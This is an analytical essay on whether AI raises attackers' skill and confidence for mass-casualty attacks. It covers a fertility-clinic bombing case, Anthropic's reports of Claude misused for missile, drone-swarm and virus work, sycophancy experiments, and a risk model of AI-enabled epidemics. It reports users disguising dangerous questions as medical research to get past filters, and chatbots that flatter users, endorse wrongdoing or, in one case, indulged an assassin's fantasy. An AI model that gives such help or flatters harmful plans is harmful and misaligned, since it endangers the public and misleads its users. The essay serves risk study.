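The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarises an FBI affidavit, attributes the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism" and "anti-natalism", and to his hostility to the pro-life movement. He believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. A clinic that helps people to have children is an obvious symbolic target for someone with these beliefs.

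Bartkus had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State who allegedly shared his views. The two met in fringe online forums and worked together for months, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Washington man supplied chemicals used in California fertility clinic bombing*. Park allegedly sent Bartkus a large quantity of a chemical used in explosives, then stayed with him from 25 January to 8 February 2025. During the visit they ran experiments in a garage, where investigators later found bomb-making chemicals. Park paid for another shipment days before the attack and flew to Europe four days after it. Polish authorities detained him, and he was arrested in New York on his return and charged with providing material support to terrorists. These are allegations in a criminal complaint, and no court has ruled on them.

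The Department of Justice mentions AI only once in its account. It says that three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions. It doesn't claim that the answers were accurate or that they improved the bomb.

The dates suggest that the interest in explosives came before the use of AI. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), Park bought the chemical in several transactions starting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before Bartkus's conversation with the chatbot. This is good evidence that a chatbot didn't give Park the idea, though his early purchases may have had another purpose. It is weaker evidence about Bartkus, because he could have decided to attack much later. But by the time of the conversation, Bartkus had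 a like-minded partner who was about to visit, so he was most likely using AI to pursue an aim he already had.

The case also gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot could give a lone attacker everything he would otherwise need from an expert. Bartkus used a chatbot, which may have saved him some reading, but he still relied on another person for materials and worked with that person on the experiments.

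Bartkus attacked one building, though someone who thinks it is best not to exist might be expected to want as many deaths as possible. He may have wanted only to destroy the clinic and die, in which case a more capable chatbot would not have made him more dangerous. Or he may have wanted far more deaths and thought a car bomb was the most he could manage. The published evidence doesn't show which is true.

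### What Anthropic found among its users

AI companies can see some weapons work that the police never learn about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases involving conventional weapons and five involving biology. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a typical sample of misuse.

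Three of the conventional cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Most of these users seem to have wanted to serve a state's armed forces or win business from them. One in China drafted a specification and a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, apparently to win approval from a defence manufacturer. Another built software for suppressing air defences, and at one point changed its default targets to sites in Taiwan. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval.

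The users in Yemen were a cell in the north of the country working on three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. They used Claude in place of human software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic blocked many but not all of their requests, and has no evidence that they produced a working weapon.

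The cell did test-fire a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. A group that can get a plausible diagnosis the same day has more reason to try again, even if the diagnosis is wrong. A quick diagnosis would help less with a biological weapon, because a rocket's failure is obvious and produces flight data, whereas a failed release, like Aum's, may produce nothing to analyse.

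In the weapons development cases, Anthropic found that the users already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. AI sped up the work of people who were already partway to a weapon. These users resemble trained people, whom many biosecurity experts consider more worrying than novices.

#### Scientists with unclear aims

The five biological cases all involve working scientists, most of them in state-backed research. Their projects included redesigning toxins and altering viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. Such work can also lead to vaccines and medicines, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. But it says that they or the services they used hid their location, and that some disguised the nature of the work.

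AI's contribution varied. Anthropic says its models gave a bird flu researcher mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning, because its safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It supplied some of the scientific ideas as well as the prose, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. Claude helped because the proposal was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

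Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not consider its cases evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

None of the five cases involves a terrorist group or a loner who wants to kill. This is weak evidence that such people are rare among Claude's users. Anthropic's filters aim to block novices who ask about known biological weapons, so those users may never build up a record worth publishing. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful aim tend to be less sophisticated, while more careful users can make dangerous questions look like medical research. The company also can't see what people do with models they download and run on their own computers.

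### Did the aim come before the AI?

In the cases with enough detail to judge, the intent to attack seems to have come before the use of AI. Boko Haram had been fighting for 14 years before the training sessions began, and the Yemeni cell already had the hardware for its rocket. The order is less certain for Livelsberger and the attacker in Pirkkala. People who ask for advice on explosives or help with a plan usually have an attack in mind, but the idea could have come from earlier conversations with a chatbot.

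The weapons were mostly familiar too, which fits terrorists' long-standing preference for dependable methods. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives two more reasons for this caution: terrorists are rarely elite scientists or engineers, and experimenting exposes a group to infiltration. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists use AI for "operational assistance", such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic bomb-making.

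The missile projects in Yemen and the Russian drone swarm are the cases where AI is most likely to have given attackers a new ambition. Both were large undertakings for small teams, and AI did work that would otherwise have needed several engineers. Without it, the teams might have attempted something simpler. But Anthropic saw only their use of Claude, and the Yemeni cell may have had the same goals before it started using Claude.

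Neither Boko Haram nor any of the individual plotters named here is known to have used AI to work on a CBRN weapon. They may not have wanted one, or they may have thought it was beyond them even with AI's help. Some may have asked an AI and received a refusal or a poor answer. Much of the evidence comes from models far less capable than today's, so it is a weak basis for predicting what the same people would try now.

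Lists of AI-assisted plots, like the older lists, tend to miss people who gave up, including anyone discouraged by a chatbot's answer. They also miss anyone whose interest began with an encouraging answer but has not yet done anything the police would notice.

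## Does AI assistance raise attackers' confidence, and is that confidence warranted?

Former members of Boko Haram praised AI's accuracy, but that doesn't show whether they were right to trust it. Confidence is *warranted* when it matches the attacker's real chance of success and unwarranted when it is higher, for example because a chatbot praised a burglar's plan without improving it.

The evidence for AI's possible effects on the decision rule varies widely, and some of these effects would discourage an attack.

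| What AI might do | Effect on the decision rule | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the attacker's skill | Raises the real chance, and $p$ if he notices | Direct, from trials with novices |
| Give fluent or flattering advice | Raises $p$ | Ordinary users, and a few militants' remarks |
| Make the work seem quicker, cheaper or safer | Lowers $C$ | Ordinary users doing simple tasks |
| Endorse a grievance | Raises $V$, lowers $C$ | Ordinary users, and one confirmed attacker |
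| Promise publicity | Raises $V$ | Conjecture |
| Refuse to help | Lowers $p$, raises $C$ | Conjecture |
| Describe the difficulties frankly | Lowers $p$ | Ordinary users |
| Make the user afraid of being watched | Raises $C$ | Conjecture |
| Help with conventional attacks | Raises $A$ | Direct for the help, none for a switch of weapon |

Even the direct evidence on skill comes from volunteers, not attackers.

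### Confidence in the uplift trials

Two of the trials with novices recorded participants' beliefs as well as their results. In the computer-based trial, Zhang and colleagues regularly asked participants for their best answer so far and their confidence in it. People with AI were more confident every time they were asked. Some of this confidence was warranted, because they also scored much higher. When their confidence was above 40%, people with AI scored higher than equally confident people without it.

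Both groups were still badly overconfident. When people with AI said they were 100% sure, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.35 for people without it. AI therefore made high confidence more reliable but also more common, and it is unclear which effect was larger. If AI moves someone from 40% sure to 100% sure, their confidence may be less accurate than before.

Small errors of this kind compound in a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the attacker thinks he has a 90% chance of completing each when he really has 80%. He would put his chance of completing all ten at $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, but his real chance is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If he needs at least a 20% chance of success to go ahead, this error would lead him to start a project he would otherwise have rejected.

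In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues asked participants how helpful they thought AI was. Between the second week and the eighth, people using AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them. Both groups gave similar ratings for effort, frustration and their own performance, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' shortcomings rather than the difficulty of the work. The AI group asked for materials sooner after starting a task but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. They seem to have acted on unwarranted confidence, although they may just have spent less time reading.

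Specialists and skilled forecasters outside the study also overestimated how much AI would help. In a companion survey, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. An attacker who has never tried laboratory work with AI must judge it mostly by its reputation, which includes experts' warnings. Zawahiri's memo suggests that such warnings can be enough to start a project.

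### Do people overrate themselves when AI helps?

Haavisto, Buschek and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people ChatGPT and 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by four points. AI may not have caused all of the overestimate, since some people overrate themselves on such tests without it.

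RealKM (2025) reports that a second study, with another 452 people, replicated the result. According to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*, half the participants could use ChatGPT and everyone could earn extra money by judging their own performance accurately, so boasting is an unlikely explanation.

Without AI, people who do badly on this kind of test tend to overestimate their scores, while those who do well tend to underestimate them. This pattern, called the Dunning-Kruger effect, disappeared among people using AI, who overestimated themselves whether they did well or badly. The people who now attempt attacks tend to be overconfident. If AI also removed capable people's self-doubt about weapons, it could lead to more attackers and better ones, though that is a long way to extrapolate from a logic test.

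Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

Other studies are less clear. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a test marked out of six. On average, people without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points, and those with AI alone by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant. Comparing only these two groups would give a narrowly significant result, but choosing one comparison after seeing the data makes a chance result more likely. If the difference is real, AI made people both more confident and more accurate about themselves. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research, cites a study in which AI tools reduced overconfidence but sometimes made people judge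 their own performance less precisely.

AI may mislead novices in particular, because they have fewer ways than experts to notice a bad answer. People often realise that a problem is hard when the answer comes slowly. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers weaken this signal and encourage people, especially novices, to accept what they read without checking it.

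### Flattery and certainty

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could make even a perfectly logical person surer of a mistake. Such a person revises beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible explanation and $d$ is new evidence. The user's belief in $h$ rises if $d$ is more likely under $h$ than under rival explanations. This reasoning works when the evidence comes from the world. But if the chatbot chose an example because it fits the user's guess, the example isn't evidence for or against that guess. A user who doesn't realise this becomes more confident with every example.

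Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, though the new sequence fits the real rule just as well. Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot showed them random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be agreeable or to confirm their guesses.

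Seeing only confirming sequences may also have kept people in the experiment. About 16% of those who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of those who saw only confirming ones. If the people who left were mostly struggling, their absence would have inflated the 29.5% figure.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits like intelligence. Most of the added certainty came from the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, while compliments mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

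The best evidence against these worries is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who had leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive such people further apart. A chatbot instructed to flatter more had a weaker moderating effect, but it didn't make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot.

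Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that most users expect flattery and discount it, so they still learn something from the facts. Consistent with this explanation, frequent AI users moved towards the middle more than others. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard chatbots, only from versions built to flatter or disagree.

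But the chatbot did make people more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Their accuracy on questions with a right answer rose too, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was warranted. Confidence in a decision is also different from $p$, because someone can leave a conversation very sure that the right choice is to give up.

These experiments suggest that an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to turn a half-formed idea into a fanatical one in a single conversation. They are weaker evidence about someone who talks to the same chatbot every night for months, or who chooses a chatbot because it agrees with him.

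### Time, effort and exposure

Righetti compares someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working with someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. The first person would need an average of 100 years of work per success, and the second only 15 months. Better odds account for most of the difference, since a year's work at 20% would average five years per success. But an attacker who expects to finish in three months also has less time to lose interest or get caught.

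AI doesn't always save as much effort as people expect. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI for 33% of tasks but used it for 47%. On easy tasks the figures were 20% and 38%, and the study found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort. People may turn to AI because it makes work feel easier. Research for a weapon is complex, however, and AI could save much more time on it.

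Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that each doubling of the effort a plot requires makes about half of would-be attackers drop out. Under this rule, AI that halved the effort would double the number of people who see a plot through. Klempner, who works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, gives no data for the rule. It would be surprising if the same dropout rate applied to both knife attacks and attacks with a virus.

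If AI lowers only the effort an attacker expects, and not the effort the work really takes, it should produce many abandoned projects.

### Grievances and glory

Flattery can also affect whether people think they are in the right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

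The 2025 version of the paper describes two of these in detail. In one, 804 people read about imaginary disputes and took the side of someone most people thought was in the wrong. Those who read a flattering AI reply rated themselves about two points higher on the scale for being in the right than those who read a critical one. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with a chatbot that didn't flatter, a flattering one raised their ratings of how right they were by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. Because both groups used a chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how people would have felt without using one.

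This is the closest controlled evidence on willingness to act, though refusing to apologise to a friend is very far from killing strangers. But a bad conscience is part of $C$ in both cases. A chatbot that tells an angry man he has been wronged may lower $C$ by easing his conscience, without teaching him anything about weapons.

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. According to Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, he had spent several weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion chatbot that allegedly indulged his fantasy of being an assassin from *Star Wars*. He described the plot as revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and believed that he and Sarai would be reunited in the afterlife. If he expected that reward even for a failed attempt, his chance of success would hardly have mattered to him. Chail had mental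 health problems, so he might have become dangerous even without a chatbot. As of December 2025, Allen considered this the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence, though a French court was considering another possible case.

A chatbot might also raise $V$ by predicting that an attack would make its user famous, but no study covered here tests this. An accurate prediction could instead lower $V$, because it is hard to claim credit for an epidemic.

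### Reasons to give up or choose something else

Refusals could discourage an attacker by making a project seem harder and riskier, or encourage one who infers that the withheld answer would have worked. Nobody has measured either effect. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so refusals had little chance to discourage them. Developers have since strengthened the safeguards on some models, so a novice today may meet more refusals.

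There is better evidence that frank answers reduce confidence. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people less certain of their political views. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their initial leaning when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In Zhang's trial, about half the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

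But attackers can choose which chatbot to believe. Rathje's participants preferred the flattering chatbots and considered the disagreeable ones biased, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the most flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. A serious attacker has a stronger reason to want honest criticism than someone chatting about politics, because he needs the project to work. A frank list of everything that could go wrong may discourage a novice, but a capable person can use it to fix the plan.

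Fear of being watched should raise $C$. Klempner argues that attackers behave differently if they think someone knows who they are, and that knowing they are watched is often enough to disrupt a plot, but again offers no data. If the scientists whom Anthropic blocked hid their locations because they feared detection, the fear changed how they worked but did not stop them, though Anthropic's cases would not include anyone it did stop.

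Boko Haram's experience suggests that AI also helps with bombs and tactics. An attacker can test bombs and rockets quickly, so his confidence in them is more likely to be warranted, and he has a reason to stay with them. But no one is known to have dropped a plan for a mass-casualty weapon because AI had made a bomb easier to build.

### What unwarranted confidence would do

The trials suggest that novices with AI are right to feel more confident about biological work on a computer, but that they are overconfident. A novice who expected the models of mid-2025 to help him succeed at laboratory work would probably have been wrong. That expectation may be more accurate today because current models are much stronger, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of them.

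An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose ten people a year attempt a mass-casualty attack, each with a 1% real chance of success, and AI gives twenty more people the confidence to try. If their confidence is unwarranted, the real chance stays at 1%. If it is warranted, suppose the chance rises to 5%.

| | Attempts a year | Real chance of success | Expected successes a year | Expected failures a year |
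|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Warranted confidence | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 28.5 |

Unwarranted confidence mostly adds failures, but it also raises the expected number of successes from one a decade to three. Warranted confidence would raise it to fifteen. The table probably overstates the harm from unwarranted confidence if the newcomers are less able than the people who would have tried anyway. It understates the harm if AI mainly removes the doubts of capable people.

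Some of the extra attempts would be discovered. Righetti cites studies in which 21% to 26% of lone actors revealed details of their plans to others. If a quarter of the plotters in the example did so, the police could learn of seven or eight plots a year instead of two or three, whether or not anyone had become more skilled.

False confidence could save lives if it drew people away from methods that work, but that possibility offers little reassurance. The average terrorist attack kills about two people. If a would-be bomber switches to a biological project with a 1% chance of success, expected deaths fall only if a successful release would kill fewer than about 200 people, and an epidemic could kill far more than that.

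Unwarranted confidence can also become warranted during a project. Righetti cites research in which lone actors were arrested an average of 1,900 days, more than five years, after their first preparations. Someone who starts because he overrates today's AI may still be working on the project several generations of models later.

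## How much would the risk rise if AI raised both skill and confidence?

That example used invented numbers. Righetti has tried to find realistic ones for a single kind of attack, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a known virus and releases it, starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti's model leaves out larger groups, states, chemical weapons and anthrax, so it covers only part of the danger. But skill and willingness to try are separate inputs, so we can work out how much each adds to the risk.

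### The model

The model multiplies six numbers:

$$A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D = \text{expected deaths a year}$$

$A$ is the number of people with a given education and enough money for the project (unrelated to the $A$ in the decision rule). $L$ is the share of them who could make a virus in a working laboratory. $O$ is the share of those who could also handle practical problems such as getting materials and avoiding the police. $R$ is the attempt rate, which Righetti defines as the share of people who put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year. $E$ is the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and $D$ is the average number of deaths if it does.

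Righetti makes the calculation separately for three groups and adds the results. The groups are people with a PhD involving laboratory work in biology (called specialists below), people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering (graduates), and everyone else with enough money.

| Input | Specialists | Graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
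| $L$, could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert opinion, forecasts, error rates in other technical work |
| $O$, could manage the rest | 67% | 33% | 33% | Past CBRN plots, other terrorism, large robberies |
| $R$, attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Past plotters, other violence, extreme beliefs |
| $E$, release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private conversations with experts |
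| $D$, deaths | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

The paper's summary table labels $O$ as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculations use it as the share who would get through.

There is little evidence on skill. Twelve experts consulted for a 2024 report estimated that highly skilled individuals had a 55–75% chance of making a virus and novices at most 5%. Answers to a later forecasting survey imply about 11% for specialists and 1% for graduates. Error rates in surgery, gliding and other technical activities suggest 13% and 0.02%, though Righetti uses these only as a rough check.

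Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Drawing on case studies of terrorists and poisoners, Righetti estimates that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, the same rule Klempner proposed without data. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. In the forecasting survey, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was only 0.8% after three months, compared with 7% after a year. Most people would therefore give up long before they had a reasonable chance. If AI let them make a year's progress in three months, about four times as many would get that far.

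Righetti notes that specialists who expect to succeed may be willing to make more attempts, but in the model everyone is equally persistent. If confidence does make people more persistent, it would raise $L$ as well as $R$.

### Where the attempt rate comes from

Nobody can count secret attempts, so Righetti compares them with things that are easier to count.

| Comparison | Attempts per million people a year |
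|---|---|
| Known plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if able | About 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | About 0.1 |
| People who act violently on extreme beliefs | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Forecasting survey, for graduates | At most 0.01 to 100 |

For the estimate from beliefs, Righetti infers from the size of online communities that about 450,000 Americans hold beliefs that could be used to justify an epidemic, then looks at how often people with jihadist, far-right or environmentalist sympathies break the law or kill for their cause. The survey gets the least weight because some of its answers look far too high. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in 1,000 would make an attempt in a year.

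Righetti estimates 0.03 for graduates, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3, and sets the rate ten times higher for specialists because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed. Amodei suggests the opposite, that the ability and the wish to kill seldom go together. Some of the paper's reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become extremists, and others thought they were more likely.

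The main text's figure for assassination plots seems to be a mistake. It gives 32 plots in 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person for one year), or roughly 0.1 per million. But the appendix gives the same 32 plots for an average population of 175 million American adults since the Second World War. That is about 14 billion person-years, or one plot for every 400 million, which is 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, so the main text's figure is about thirty times too high.

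The figure for known plotters may also be too high. It comes from two cases in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million, but 20 million graduates over thirty years would be 600 million person-years, which gives 0.003 per million. A different count in the appendix does support 0.01. The appendix's overall estimate, based on its combined evidence, is 0.001 attempts per million person-years, a thirtieth of the rate the model uses for graduates.

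The model's rate also looks high compared with other kinds of violence. A rate of 0.03 per million is one attempt a year for every 33 million people. American adults carried out mass public shootings at about half that rate between 1976 and 2018, and Righetti thinks that attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than such shootings. If the model's rates apply to everyone in the three groups, not just those with the skill to succeed, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in thirty years, but the public record contains a handful at most.

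The record could be missing most such projects, because abandoned ones rarely leave a trace. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. Over the same period, that would be thirty times the public count. The rate for graduates still seems more likely to be too high than too low, but nobody can rule out either.

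### What changes with AI

In the main AI scenario, models pass two tests and nobody adds new protections. In a laboratory trial, the models would enable an extra 10% of graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In a planning exercise, they would help graduates write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in an earlier study. Mid-2025 models did not pass the first test in Hong's trial.

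In this scenario, Righetti raises $L$ from 20% to 40% for specialists, from 1% to 11% for graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for others. $O$ stays the same because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help with the practical side, but the people who got through the laboratory stage would be less exceptional than before.

In Righetti's estimate, the attempt rate doubles for graduates and others. The reason, given in a footnote, is that more people might be willing to try "if people know an AI increases their success rate by a lot". This is an effect of confidence, but Righetti gives no data on its size.

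To allow for uncertainty, Righetti ran the model many times with values drawn at random from a range for each input. With the AI, the central estimate of the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the chance of an epidemic are very wide, 0.02–1.4% without the AI and 0.15–12.75% with it.

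Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. They had read the draft's estimates and reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. One expected attempts to rise in every group, perhaps most among graduates, while another considered raising the attempt rates but decided that it would be "too speculative".

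### Separating skill from confidence

The values in the summary table are enough to separate the two effects. At baseline, 150,000 specialists × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.0060 capable attempts a year. Adding the other groups and multiplying by the 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic gives a total risk of 0.17% a year.

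| | Baseline | More skill | More skill and more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attempts a year, specialists | 0.0060 | 0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| Capable attempts a year, graduates | 0.0020 | 0.0218 | 0.0436 |
| Capable attempts a year, others | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 0.0132 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.38% |

The increase in skill alone multiplies the risk by about 4.7. If greater confidence also doubles the attempt rate of non-specialists, that multiplies the risk by a further 1.7, so the total rise is about eightfold. On these numbers, skill matters much more than confidence, but an estimate that left out confidence would miss about 40% of the final risk.

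The effect of extra attempts by novices depends on their skill. If novices tried twice as often but gained no skill, the risk would rise only from 0.17% to 0.23%, or 1.3 times, because specialists account for 70% of the baseline risk. Once AI has made novices more capable, specialists account for only 30%, and extra attempts by novices add much more risk. Measuring each effect separately and multiplying them would therefore underestimate the rise as sixfold instead of eightfold.

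These results differ from Righetti's central estimates of 0.15% and 1.0% mainly because the paper gives two values of $O$ for non-specialists, 33% in the summary table and 26% in the detailed tables. With 26%, the same arithmetic gives 0.16% at baseline, 0.69% with more skill and 1.14% with more attempts as well. The rest of the difference probably comes from rounding and from the simulations, because the median product of many uncertain numbers is not generally equal to the product of their central values.

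The paper's figures for deaths may understate the average. A 1.0% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people means about 25,000 expected deaths a year, but the central estimate is 14,000. That estimate appears to be a median, which gives little weight to the few simulations with enormous death tolls, while the average rises with them. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average.

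### If attempts follow expected success

Doubling is only one guess about how would-be attackers respond to better odds. A simple way to represent other possibilities is to let the attempt rate depend on $p$, a person's own estimate of the chance of success:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{e}$$

People ignore their chances of success if $e$ is 0, and attempts rise in proportion to perceived success if $e$ is 1. In the AI scenario, the real chance of success rises elevenfold for graduates and tenfold for others. If they judge this change correctly, attempts would double if $e$ were about 0.3 and rise fivefold if it were about 0.7.

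The table shows the yearly chance of an epidemic for different responses by non-specialists, with specialists' attempts unchanged. The middle column shows that chance if the non-specialists' new confidence were entirely unwarranted.

| Non-specialists' attempt rate | No extra skill | Extra skill |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.17% | 0.81% |
| Doubled | 0.23% | 1.38% |
| Five times as high | 0.38% | 3.08% |
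| In proportion to the gain in skill ($e = 1$) | 0.69% | 6.35% |

If greater confidence led to five times as many attempts, it would multiply the risk by 3.8 on top of the increase from greater skill, and so would matter nearly as much as skill.

Some evidence suggests that attempts respond strongly to the chance of success. In the hijacking data, attempts fell roughly in proportion to the chance of success, so $e$ was close to 1. In the model's baseline, specialists are twenty times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory, and Righetti assumes that they try ten times as often. If expected success explained the whole difference in attempts, $e$ would be about 0.8, and graduates with AI would try about six times as often as before. But Righetti attributes some of the difference to specialists' greater awareness of such attacks, so six times is probably too high.

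There are also good reasons to expect little change. Terrorists tend to prefer dependable methods, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) argues, and making a virus would be far from reliable even in the AI scenario. An average graduate who tried would have an 11% chance of making the virus, a 33% chance of completing the remaining steps and a 20% chance that it spread. Together, these give a 0.7% chance of causing an epidemic, up from 0.07%. People who judged their odds correctly would see a tenfold improvement but still expect to fail more than 99 times out of 100.

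### Multiplying and thresholds

In a model that multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the result, whatever the others are. Halving a group's attempt rate therefore reduces the risk it poses as much as halving its skill. Within a single group, no input, whether skill or motivation, is the binding constraint.

Raising two inputs together can still increase the risk far more than raising either alone. Righetti finds that raising graduates' laboratory success to 10%, with everything else at baseline, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, leaves expected deaths below about 33,000. Raising both takes them above 100,000.

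The decision rule works differently, because each person has a threshold below which he does not try. Suppose twenty people a year would like to start an epidemic, and each will try only if he puts his chance of success at 10% or more. If the chance is 4% and they all know it, nobody tries. Doubling the chance to 8% changes nothing, and neither does adding twenty more people like them, because they all still lack the confidence to try. When the chance reaches 10%, all twenty try and two can be expected to succeed. Multiplying the inputs instead would give only a 25% rise in risk between 8% and 10%.

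Real people have different thresholds, so attempts would increase over a range of odds, not all at once. If thresholds varied enormously, attempts would roughly follow the smooth formula above. If many people had similar thresholds, attempts could stay near zero through years of improving AI and then rise quickly. The attempt rate in Righetti's model comes from decades in which almost any amateur would have been right to expect failure, so it is little evidence of how many people would try if they thought they had a one in ten chance.

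The odds in the AI scenario make thresholds especially important. A graduate who needed a 10% chance of causing an epidemic would still not try if he knew that his chance was 0.7%. An increase in attempts would have to come from people who accept very poor odds, are unusually capable, or greatly overestimate their chances.

### What other forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

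This fivefold rise is close to the effect of skill alone in the worked example. But the survey covers laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups as well as lone actors, and it sets a higher minimum number of deaths. It also isn't independent of Righetti's model, which uses answers from the same survey as evidence for several inputs.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned forecasters again about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

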